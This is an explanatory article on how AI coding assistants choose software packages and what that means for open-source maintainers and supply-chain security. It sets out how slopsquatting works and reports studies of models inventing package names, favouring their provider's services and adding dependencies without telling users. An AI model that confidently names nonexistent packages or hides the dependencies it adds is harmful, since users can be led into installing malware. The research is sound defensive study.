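# How AI coding assistants affect trust and maintenance in open source

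## Packages, registries and the people who maintain them

Open-source software can be read, used, changed and shared by anyone under the terms of its licence. Most programs written today contain a good deal of it. A programmer who needs code to read a spreadsheet or draw a chart seldom writes it, because somebody has already published it as a package, a unit of reusable code that one command can install. Registries are public services that store and distribute packages. PyPI, the Python Package Index, hosts packages for Python, and npm hosts them for JavaScript. The code-hosting company GitHub owns npm and promised when it bought the registry that the public part would stay free.

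People used to choose packages themselves, but AI coding assistants, meaning any AI tools that write code, now make a growing share of those choices. This matters to maintainers, whose income and reputation often depend on programmers noticing their work. It also matters for security, because an installed package usually runs with the permissions of whoever installed it.

### From a need to an installed package

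Suppose a programmer wants to shrink a website's JavaScript files so that its pages load faster. They might use a search engine, look on npm's website or ask a colleague, and they are likely to come across uglify-js, a package that compresses JavaScript. To compare it with other packages, they can use its registry page, which typically shows a description, the date of the latest version, a download count and a link to the source code. Other sites display the same registry with more features to help programmers choose. One of them, npmx, gathers the links to online playgrounds from a package's description so that visitors can try the code without copying it, according to *Features everyone should steal from npmx* (2026). Careful programmers also read some of the documentation and look through the open bug reports, but many programmers skip this step.

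The choice of package is recorded in the project's manifest, the file that lists its dependencies (the packages it needs to run) and often their versions. In a JavaScript project this file is called package.json, and the command "npm install uglify-js" downloads the package and adds a line for it to the file. By default that line also allows later compatible versions, so installing from the same manifest next month can bring in different code unless the project keeps a lockfile, which fixes the exact versions. Python's standard installer, pip, downloads the package but doesn't change the manifest, so the programmer adds the line by hand or with another tool.

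The chosen package usually has dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, and the installer fetches them all. Most packages reach people this way, not because anyone typed their names, as npm explains on a page about its front page. Someone who picked one package can end up running code from many maintainers they have never heard of.

An npm package can include scripts that run before, during or after installation. These have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Until July 2026, npm ran them automatically, including those of indirect dependencies. GitHub called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). It explains that attackers favour them because a script can steal passwords immediately, before anyone starts the program.

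Version 12 of npm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The programmer can approve packages by name, and npm saves the approvals in package.json (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). An unapproved script does not normally stop the installation. Trent (2026) notes in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that npm skips the script with a warning and still runs the project's own scripts. The change only restricts code that runs during installation, so a malicious package can still do damage later, when the program loads it.

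In Python, the risk depends on the format of the download. A wheel is a ready-built package that pip mostly just unpacks. A source distribution has to be built first, and in older projects pip does this by running the package's setup.py file, as pip's *setup.py* documentation describes. That file is an ordinary program. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* points out that it could read the user's login keys before anyone has used the package. Newer projects name a build tool in place of setup.py, but building still runs code under the package's control. Even "pip download" can run the package's code, because pip may have to build a source distribution to learn what it depends on. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* demonstrates this with a setup.py that leaves a file on the user's disk.

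### What the registries check

Churilov (2026) writes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register packages on PyPI and npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. PyPI says on its blog that it now automatically rejects disposable email addresses and files that break certain packaging rules. These checks cover the account and the form of the file, so a well-formed package can pass them even if it does something quite different from its description.

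The openness is deliberate, and it lets a student publish on the same terms as a large company. It would also be hard to give up at the present scale. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) counts 11.18 million npm releases during 2025, which is more than 30,000 a day and too many to read by hand.

In late October 2026, PyPI's home page showed 928,990 projects, just over 10 million releases and 1,135,222 users. The size of npm depends on the counting method. Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing dependencies, gives a cumulative total of 5.59 million packages. *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (Li, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,749,794 from the registry in January 2026. Most of the gap is probably packages that have since disappeared, which a cumulative count would still include. Not every package is actively maintained. piwheels' *PyPI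 stats 2026* (2026) found that 216,019 PyPI packages, 29.3% of its total, had only one version.

Open registration also allows attacks that exploit package names. Typosquatting means registering a package under a name one or two keystrokes away from a legitimate one, in the hope that someone will mistype. Dependency confusion means publishing a package under the same name as a company's internal one, so that the company's installer fetches the public one instead. AI models have made a third attack possible, slopsquatting, which exploits package names that the models invent.

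### Stars, downloads and dependents

Since nobody vouches for a new package, programmers judge its quality by reputation signals, usually stars, downloads and dependents (projects that rely on it). These counts can differ enormously for the same package. Ecosyste.ms is an open service that collects data on packages. In its *npmjs.org "ecmascript" keyword* listing, uglify-js has three maintainers, 13,150 stars, 150 million downloads in the past month and about 2.2 million dependent repositories (online folders that each hold a project's code and history).

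A GitHub star is a bookmark that any user can add with a click, without having used the code. A fork takes slightly more commitment, since it is a copy of the repository under another account, often made to change something. Stars still influence developers' choices. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Borges and Valente in which three out of four developers considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a GitHub project. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) report in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that only 10.32 million of roughly 125 million GitHub repositories had ever received a star.

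A download is a successful request for a package's file, and npm said years ago that it counted these requests from its server logs. Downloads include indirect dependencies and requests from automated build systems, which fetch every package afresh each time they test a program. Sonatype attributes much of the registries' traffic to these systems. PyPI Stats, a site that charts Python downloads, warns that its numbers may include automated builds and mirrors, which are servers that copy the registry.

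Download counts can also understate installations. npm once estimated that about 66% of installations needed no download because the files were already on the user's machine. At the time, npm served a little over a billion downloads a week. Sonatype's total for 2025 was 7.97 trillion, or about 153 billion a week, and I don't expect the old share to still hold after that growth.

 A rise in downloads can mean more users, or the same users with more build servers.

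Dependents are the projects that declare a package in their manifests. Of the three measures, this comes closest to recording a decision, since a person or a tool had to add the package to the manifest. However, it misses private company code and can include abandoned projects for years. Dependents are also rarer than stars, and Koren and colleagues found only 392,828 projects that had ever appeared as a dependency of another. The two measures differ widely for uglify-js, which has about 167 dependent repositories for every star, so most of the projects that rely on it have no corresponding star.

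### What maintainers get in return

A maintainer reviews changes to a package, fixes its bugs and publishes its releases. Many changes arrive as pull requests, which are proposals from other people that the maintainer accepts or refuses. The package is free, so any reward for the maintainer has to come indirectly.

Koren and colleagues describe several ways maintainers can benefit from their work, though many get little more than thanks. A well-known package builds its maintainer's reputation, which helps them find a job. Documentation and public discussion bring in consulting and support work. Some maintainers sell extras, such as a hosted version or additional features for companies. Others receive sponsorship from users, or work for an employer that relies on the package and lets them maintain it in paid hours.

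Most of these routes depend on people engaging directly with the project by reading its documentation, asking questions, reporting faults or sponsoring it. A maintainer who sells extras through the project's website, for example, cares a great deal about how many people visit it. Employers' time is the clearest exception, because a company that pays an engineer to maintain a package its own products need has little reason to care about visits from strangers.

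Koren and colleagues use the example of Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator, Adam Wathan, reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. One company's account isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened to the business, but it does show that a project's use can grow while its income falls.

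### Where an assistant comes in

How much an assistant changes this process depends on how many of the steps it takes over. Autocomplete, the oldest form, suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types. If it suggests a line that loads a package that isn't installed, the program will fail until the programmer installs it, which gives them an obvious chance to look the package up first.

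A chat assistant takes over the search for packages and most of the comparison between them. If a programmer asks how to shrink JavaScript files, the assistant can reply with a package name, sample code and the command to install it. The programmer still has to run the command, but checking the name first is optional.

A coding agent edits files and runs commands, so it can choose a package, add it to the manifest and install it during a larger task. Some setups require the agent to ask permission before it installs anything. Even then, the person is deciding whether to allow a command, which is a much narrower question than which package to use. Without that step, the person sees the choice only if they read the finished work. Koren and colleagues note that a developer working this way may not know which packages the agent added.

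Project owners can use written instructions to give coding agents more freedom. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examined the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source applications built largely with agents in the autumn of 2026. Each application has an instruction file that tells agents to work autonomously and consult a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets. Agents may therefore choose a dependency without asking, unless its licence raises a question.

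Mediated use is the use of a package through an assistant, without direct engagement. In practice, the line between mediated and direct use is blurry. An experienced programmer may tell an agent which package to install and then read every line it writes, while a hurried one may paste commands from a chat window without reading them. An agent may also fetch the documentation page, but it won't hire the maintainer, as a human reader might.

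Agents are no longer rare. Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes) credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. The count is approximate because many uses of AI leave no credit line and commits in copied repositories can be counted twice.

Researchers have studied these changes using several methods. In prompt experiments, they give several models the same requests and record which packages the models suggest, as Churilov did with 199,840 answers from five models. Nobody installs the packages, so the results only show what models suggest. Repository records show which packages were added to real manifests, but seldom who chose them. Market data cover whole registries but do not identify causes, and Malo and colleagues acknowledge that their series cannot establish that agents caused the growth in new packages. Economic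 models work out what would happen if users and maintainers responded to incentives in a stated way. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from field experiments, in which researchers change one thing, such as a star count, for randomly chosen real projects. Surveys record what the maintainers who respond say about their work. Incident reports can prove that an attack took place, but cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

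## Prompt experiments: which packages models choose

To see which packages models choose, researchers give them programming tasks that name no package and count what the code imports (loads into the program). Early experiments found that models kept choosing from a small set of well-known packages. But in tests from 2026, newer models often chose newer packages or wrote the code themselves instead of using a package.

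### Models from before 2025

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released between late 2022 and late 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the exact percentages describe older models.

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python exercises with reference solutions. The researchers kept 525 whose descriptions don't mention the external packages (those that don't come with Python) used in the solution. Each model answered each task three times, with an instruction to use at least one external package.

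Across all these answers, each model used only 32 to 39 distinct packages. The top three were the same for every model: NumPy for numerical arrays, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. Twist and colleagues see this as a lack of diversity, since more than 7,000 Python packages had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But the reference solutions to the same 525 tasks use only 34 packages, so the tasks probably don't require many more.

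The NumPy results are better evidence of a habit. In 305 of the tasks, the reference solution doesn't use NumPy, but at least one model imported it in 192 of them. The count for individual models ranged from 76 tasks (DeepSeek-LLM) to 165 (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

The instruction to import an external package could explain some of this. One task asks for lists of random integers and the mean of each, which Python's built-in modules can handle in a few lines, so a model told to use an external package may well add NumPy just to comply. The researchers tested this with two of the models by making the external package optional, then dropping the instruction, then asking for built-in modules "unless strictly necessary". Only the last version clearly reduced external imports, and those that remained came from the same familiar set of packages.

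In a second, more open-ended experiment, each model wrote the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each, and could use any packages. Seven of the eight models used SQLAlchemy, a package for working with databases, in every database project, and the eighth used it in 99 out of 100. All eight used Requests and BeautifulSoup in every web scraper.

Twist and colleagues also picked out alternatives that were gaining GitHub stars faster than the models' usual choices. The first two rows below come from the BigCodeBench tasks and the last two from the projects.

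| Kind of task | Usual choice (first release) | Use | Faster-growing alternative | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | pandas (2010) | 58% | Polars (2020) | none |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% | Plotly (2013) | one task |
| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% | FastAPI (2018) | 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% | Ray (2016) | 16% |
| | | | Celery (2009) | 0.4% |

Star growth measures attention, so the table doesn't show that the alternatives would have suited the tasks better. Age doesn't fully explain the models' choices, because they hardly used Celery, which is six years older than Dask.

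The models' advice did not reliably predict their code. The researchers asked each model to rank the best packages for each project, then used Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, to compare that list with the packages it had used. Only nine of the 40 combinations of model and project showed a statistically significant match. Qwen-2.5-Coder, for example, recommended Dask first for distributed computing but used Ray all 100 times.

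However, this test overstates the mismatch for a programmer who only wants the top recommendation. None of the database or web server rankings matched significantly, but the first recommendation was also the most-used package in 15 of those 16 cases. Most of the disagreement was further down the lists, where many packages were never used.

### Answers to Stack Overflow questions

People usually ask assistants about a problem they already have, often with some code attached. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) came closer to this in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, which gave six models from 2024 the title and text of 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, with no further instructions.

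The answers imported 87 distinct names. Of these, 47 were packages on PyPI, 36 came with Python, and the researchers could not match the other four to either. Each name counts once however often it appeared, so these figures don't measure how concentrated the models' choices were. Some questions mention a package, so the person asking has already made part of the choice.

Most of the PyPI packages were established. The median package had 6,962 GitHub stars, 1,140 dependents and a first release almost eight years earlier. About 91% of the licences were permissive, so companies can use the code in closed products. To check whether the models were just repeating answers from their training data, Latendresse and colleagues tried 71 newer questions. They found no significant difference in the kind of package the models chose, although samples this small could miss a moderate difference.

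The four unmatched names were more a practical nuisance than an error. Three were import names that differ from the package's name on PyPI. For example, a program imports cv2, but the user has to install opencv-python. These three names appeared 24 times, and only five of the answers explained what to install. A beginner who guesses the package name from the import line may install the wrong package or nothing at all.

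### Agents that write the code themselves

None of those models worked as a coding agent or could look through a project first. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four small starter projects. They sent it 2,430 requests, such as "add user authentication", across three models and 20 categories of tool. They published the results through Amplifying, a company that sells this kind of benchmark to makers of developer tools.

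Claude Code wrote its own solution in 12% of the answers with an identifiable choice, more often than it chose any single named tool. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the test in mid-2026 with two newer models. The share rose to 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5, compared with between 11% and 13.7% for the three older models.

Caching (keeping recent results so that a program needn't compute them again) changed the most. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of cases. When asked to add caching to a Python service, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate data store, and the package to connect to it. Fable 5 wrote a small in-memory cache and included an explanation that this was enough for a program running as a single process. All 16 caches it wrote came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement.

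This is the best available evidence that agents are starting to do without packages, but it doesn't measure packages avoided. Many of the tools in the test are paid services, such as Stripe for payments. "Custom" code can also have dependencies, as with the home-made Python login systems, which used two PyPI packages, passlib and python-jose. In one case Fable 5 avoided a service because only a human could create the account, which would be a smaller obstacle with a developer present. Claude Code itself sorted the answers into categories, and when Ong and Vikati checked 50 of its "custom" labels by hand, about 80% were right.

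Other research suggests that agents sometimes write new code even when suitable code is already available. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 series of five related tasks in existing Python projects. After the first task, 13.8% of the series contained a rewritten version of a function that the project already had. By the fifth task, 50.8% did, while the share of passing tests barely changed. The agents nearly always opened their own earlier code but used less and less of it, so finding the code was not the main problem. The study looked at functions inside a project, however, and agents may treat published packages differently.

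*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports that more capable models made more use of a particular package when the prompt asked them to use it. Under a minimal prompt, however, one model never opened the package in 24% of its attempts. These findings are compatible, since a capable model could be better both at using a package on request and at managing without one.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by June 2026, nobody had run a controlled experiment on how coding agents choose between existing packages and custom code. The researchers have registered a plan for one with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some runs will include a file with instructions to prefer existing packages, some will include a file with instructions to prefer custom code, and some will include neither. The researchers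 will also check whether the agents tell the user about each package they add.

### Do models favour their own provider?

Some packages tie a project to a company. For instance, code that stores files with Amazon usually imports Amazon's client package, boto3. A company that sells both a model and cloud services therefore has an interest in which packages the model uses.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark for detecting such a bias. The benchmark has 20 scenarios, such as storing files or turning speech into text, in which several companies offer comparable services. The researchers tested ten models with ties to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba (OpenAI's models counted as Microsoft's) and three models with no such ties.

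In each scenario, a model's bias was the share of its answers that used its own provider minus the average share that used that provider among the three unaffiliated models. If a Google model chose Google 50% of the time and the unaffiliated models averaged 30%, the bias would be 20 percentage points. The subtraction is needed because a service may be popular with every model.

When the models answered a prompt, six of the ten showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider. The largest bias was 18.8 points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not consistently reduce the bias. It was generally larger when models worked as agents and built a ten-file project, reaching 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Amazon's Nova Pro.

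An early choice also tended to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google made up 90.3% of its choices in later files whose tasks did not depend on the first. Much of this could be ordinary consistency, since there are good reasons to keep a project with one provider. To test that, Catal and colleagues fixed the provider in the first file. Three models mostly kept the provider they were given, but did so 20 to 28 points more often when it was their own.

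These results show a pattern in the code but don't establish a motive. A company's model may simply have been trained on more of that company's documentation. The services also differ in popularity and maturity, and the comparison with unaffiliated models only partly corrects for those differences.

*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) found that the two agents had the same top choice in seven of 12 categories, and that this choice was custom code in six of the seven. Some of their disagreements matched company ownership, but the study does not settle why.

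### Why models have these defaults

Models learn from public code, and popular packages appear in more of it. This would explain why models from six companies made similar choices in the experiment by Twist and colleagues, who found a moderate correlation between the package rankings of every pair of models.

But frequency in the training data can't explain everything. Ong and Vikati found that in one starter project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a JavaScript database package, 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 always chose its newer rival Drizzle. They attributed the change to Opus 4.6's more recent training data. Yet Amplifying later listed the same training cutoff, August 2025, for both models. The mix of data may have differed, or the cause may be post-training, when developers later adjust a model's behaviour, partly by rewarding some answers over others. Outsiders can't easily tell which,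 because companies rarely disclose what they train on.

The wording of the request matters too, though apparently less than the project does. In the original Claude Code test, five phrasings of the same request led to the same top choice about 76% of the time. In the Fable 5 test, the top choice changed between starter projects in 13 of the 20 categories. Amplifying also found that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 chose different tools when asked the same questions in English and in Chinese.

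Preferring popular packages is often sensible. They have more documentation and more users to find bugs, and the next programmer to work on the code probably already knows them. Requests and BeautifulSoup are good choices for someone who needs a working web scraper today. NumPy is harder to justify in a program that only needs a few averages, because the project gains little from it and has another dependency to keep up to date.

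These defaults mainly harm people who aren't part of the conversation, such as package maintainers. A package like Polars gains no users from a model that never suggests it, however good the package is. Twist and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which generated code becomes training data and makes the same packages even more dominant. Prompt experiments can't detect such a loop, so testing for it would require market data.

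### Do models revive abandoned packages?

Snyk's *The 89% Problem* (2026) argues almost the opposite, that assistants are bringing millions of abandoned packages back into use. Snyk, which sells tools that check the health of packages, classes 89.5% of open-source packages as dormant. It argues that models, because they trained on all of these packages, will recommend them in a way that people wouldn't.

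The 89.5% describes what has been published, not what models suggest. Snyk does not measure how often models choose dormant packages, and its one example is a conversation in which a model recommended gorilla/sessions, an archived Go package. The argument also has a gap, because if models favour the packages that appear most often in their training data, they should almost never suggest one that almost nobody used. The packages that Latendresse and colleagues collected were in good health, with a median of roughly two releases every three months.

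It is more plausible that models sometimes choose a package that was popular when their training data was collected but has since lost its maintainer. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) notes that registries often keep deprecated packages available, so the package still installs and the user may not notice that bug fixes have stopped. The Stack Overflow study can't rule out a few such cases, since a median is little guide to the worst packages in a sample.

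Counting the deprecated packages that models choose requires care with names. All six models in the Stack Overflow study imported sklearn, which is the correct import name for scikit-learn, a popular and actively maintained package. But PyPI lists a package called sklearn as deprecated, so a simple automated check would report scikit-learn as abandoned.

### What the prompts leave out

Twist and colleagues told models to use an external package in their main experiment, so the results can't show how often models would add one unprompted. They tested softer wording on only two of the eight models. In the tests of Claude Code, the agent was free to write its own code instead of using a package, and it often did.

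Most of these prompts also give the model no existing code. A real project already has a manifest and its own conventions, and an agent adding a chart to a program that uses Plotly has good reason to use Plotly again. The starter projects in the Claude Code tests supply some of this context, but they are small and new. Choices may be more varied in real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents imported a broad set of packages.

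The most serious gap is that none of these researchers gave the same tasks to programmers with a search engine and an ordinary amount of time. A reference solution can't replace that comparison, because it records only one acceptable answer, not the range people would give. Programmers also follow stars and other signs of popularity, so without a human baseline, readers can't tell from a figure such as Flask's 88% whether assistants have narrowed people's choices or merely copied them.

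## Prompt experiments: package names that do not exist

Invented package names are one of the easier mistakes to measure, because a name is either in the registry or not. In the most thorough recent test, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages that models mentioned did not exist.

The mistake usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. It becomes dangerous if someone has registered the invented name.

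### How slopsquatting works

Slopsquatting means registering a package, usually a malicious one, under a name that models tend to invent. The attacker asks models ordinary programming questions, notes which package names in the answers are missing from the registry, and publishes a package under one of them. If a programmer later asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine.

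In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes malware under a package name that models repeatedly invent, rather than a misspelling that people are likely to type, as in typosquatting. A programmer can therefore install malware even after copying the name correctly. The attacker needs no special access to the model and no contact with the victim, and publishing on PyPI or npm is free.

The word "slopsquatting" combines "typosquatting" with "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. Andrew Nesbitt, who created Ecosyste.ms, recalls that it came out of a conversation in April 2025 with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. They were discussing how registries' logs of failed requests could reveal which non-existent packages people were trying to install. Nesbitt said that the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested this one, and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Gooding (2025)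 explained the term on the blog of Socket, a security company, on 8 April. The idea is older, and Nesbitt credits the security researcher Bar Lanyado with documenting it in 2023.

Models also invent version numbers for real packages. Compare the Cloud reports that in a Sonatype test of recent models, about one in 16 upgrade recommendations named a version that didn't exist. Attackers can't exploit those errors in the same way, because only a package's own maintainers can publish new versions of it.

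### The first large test

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. The other half were programming tasks that a model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. The tested models generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

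The researchers had difficulty telling which packages the code needed, because import names don't always match package names and only 7% of the answers included an install command. So they also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, then asked which packages the original task required. They compared the names with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

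The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that did not exist, with 205,474 distinct invented names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. The overall 19.7% that articles often quote mostly reflects the open models, because they made up 13 of the 16.

Some rates from this period may be too high. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out that modules included with a language, such as Python's math, don't appear in any registry, so a check against the registry alone counts them as invented. In their tests of eight small open models, this error raised the measured rate for Python by as much as 9.4 percentage points.

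Spracklen and colleagues tested whether models repeat invented names by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten answers, and in 39% it never reappeared. Only the repeated names are much use to an attacker. Restricting the models to their most likely words did not reduce the overall rate of invented names, which suggests that such a name is often the model's most likely output rather than a result of random sampling.

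Most of the invented Python names were not simple misspellings, since only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name. Just 0.17% were packages that PyPI had since deleted, which models might have remembered. Confusion between languages explained more names than deleted packages did, since 8.7% were real packages on npm.

### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, with one answer per prompt. The figures below come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, published in November 2026, which replaced all the results in the first three.

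For the new version, Churilov looked up every candidate name in the live registries using two different methods, then repeated both at least 12 hours later. Churilov counted a name as missing only if all four lookups failed to find it, and put conflicting results in a separate "unknown" category. Churilov also compared dates, so a name still counted as invented if someone had registered it after the model's answer.

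The table gives the share of all package mentions that were invented and the share of answers that contained at least one invented name. The last two columns split the first share by language.

| Model | Share of mentions | Share of answers | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
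| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

One of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers imported the real package @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node alongside a nonexistent one, @opentelemetry/auto, whose name looks like a shortened form of the first. This example is harmless because outsiders can't publish under @opentelemetry, which is a scope, a prefix that belongs to one npm account or organisation.

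The rates are close to those of the best models in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest at 3.59%. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took the names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues relied heavily on asking the models for lists. But commercial models don't seem to have improved much on these prompts. The best open models probably have improved, since DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, had a rate similar to the others. Churilov did not test the smaller open models that people run on their own computers, which may still do much worse.

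GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the next because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Those answers contain no packages, so they lower its share of faulty answers without making its package names more reliable. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, and it might do better with its normal settings.

All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's less consistent naming gives models more ways to combine words into a plausible but wrong name. The method may also explain part of the gap. Churilov used a list of about 1,157 common import names to avoid counting correct ones as inventions, but rarer correct names are still counted, a problem that mainly affects Python.

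The rates also depend on the prompts. Across the five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package name mentions were invented in answers to the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% for the two sets of model-written tasks. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which could make the 2026 rates artificially low.

### Names that all five models invented

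All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names make up 4.6% of the 2,282 distinct names in the test but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363).

This is compatible with Spracklen and colleagues' finding that 81% of invented names came from a single model, because most invented names are rare while a few come up repeatedly. The frequent ones matter more to an attacker, since a single package could reach users of several companies' assistants.

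Just over half of the shared names are one character away from a real package. Churilov suspects that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials and forum posts, which may refer to a package by an informal name. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. Four of the npm names belong to the web framework Ember, whose code uses import names that look like separate packages but are part of the main one. If several companies' models learned the same mistake from the same public text, correcting one company's model won't correct the others.

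Many articles cite higher figures that Churilov has withdrawn. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names, 53 of which outsiders could register. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026) and 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, both repeat the 127 and the 53, but they appeared before the correction.

The earlier versions checked names against package lists from 2025, so they counted some newer packages as invented. They also treated correct import names as wrong package names and included names that the registries would never accept. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correction removed 296 of 1,394 supposedly invented mentions. Of these, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no one could register. The other 12 were mostly cases the new checks couldn't settle.

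The figure of 127 was also a miscount. The stored data contained 139 shared names under the old method, and removing 35 of them, including 26 correct import names, left 104.

The figure of 53 combined 41 names that PyPI considered available with 12 that Socket considered available on npm. All 12 npm names remain in the corrected set. PyPI didn't say which 41 names it meant, so Churilov could not work out how many of them remain and gives no new total.

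### How often someone registers an invented name

An invented package name is dangerous only once someone has registered it. Churilov was able to measure how often that happens after publishing the list of shared names by mistake. Churilov sent the list privately to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026, then accidentally uploaded it to a public repository the next day, where it stayed until 7 November. If attackers search for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

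Churilov wrote down the analysis plan before checking the registries. The main comparison was between published names and unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched for length and frequency. Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names in this comparison, while two of the 101 unpublished names now had packages.

Publication had no detectable effect, but the test was small and could reliably detect only a large increase, such as from 1% to about 10.5%. The list also attracted little attention, with 20 downloads of an archived copy and one public copy of the repository. A list that circulated widely among attackers could have a different effect.

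Within about six months, someone had published packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). One contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, one of them a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Some could be malicious, but researchers also reserve names to protect people, and a developer may have happened to choose the same name.

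The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Churilov calls these natural targets for slopsquatting because models keep suggesting the names after the registries have removed the malicious packages.

This is less worrying for the 13 npm names, because npm had replaced those packages with its own placeholders and Socket judged that outsiders could not exploit a name that npm holds. It is unclear whether PyPI would let someone register its ten names again. The history also does not show that the original attackers were targeting AI users, since a person might guess the same name a model generates, or type it by mistake.

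Claude Haiku 4.5 invented at least one package name in 2.34% of its answers, and 1.1% of invented names were later registered as packages. Multiplying these rates gives a rough estimate that one answer in 3,900 would contain an invented name that somebody had since registered. For the other models, the same calculation gives between one in 2,700 and one in 4,200.

This estimate assumes that each faulty answer contains one invented name, and that registered names appear in answers as often as unregistered ones. The second assumption could easily fail, because each of the 104 shared names appeared about 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. Registering a few of the frequent names would therefore raise the risk considerably. The estimate also describes the end of the six-month period, when all 25 packages had appeared, and assumes that people ask questions similar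 to the test prompts.

The estimate also measures how often answers include registered names, not how often they lead to attacks. The same calculation with only the one confirmed malicious package gives about one answer in 98,000, though the rate could be higher if any of the 22 uninspected packages are malicious. For an attack to succeed, the programmer or agent would still have to install the package before the registry removed it.

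The odds are low for a single answer, at one in 3,900, but assistants answer many questions. A million similar answers would include about 256 that pointed to a newly registered package. The calculation leaves out the 23 names with a malware history and any invented name that spreads when people or agents copy it between projects.

### Requests that already contain a false name

In these tests the model had to come up with the package name itself. Models do much worse when a programmer asks for help with a non-existent package, perhaps after reading about it on a blog or in another assistant's answer.

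*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 difficult requests, most of which no program could satisfy. Some were for mathematically impossible algorithms, and others were for code that used made-up packages or language features. The models were supposed to point out the problem, and they failed if they wrote the code anyway, even with a warning.

Larger models were much better than smaller ones at recognising impossible algorithms. The gain was smaller for made-up packages and features, where the failure rate fell from 88% for the smallest models to 61% for the largest. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names, which look suspicious, but when a fictional name looked normal, they wrote code for it 94% of the time. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest failure rate overall, even described one non-existent package as a Microsoft library.

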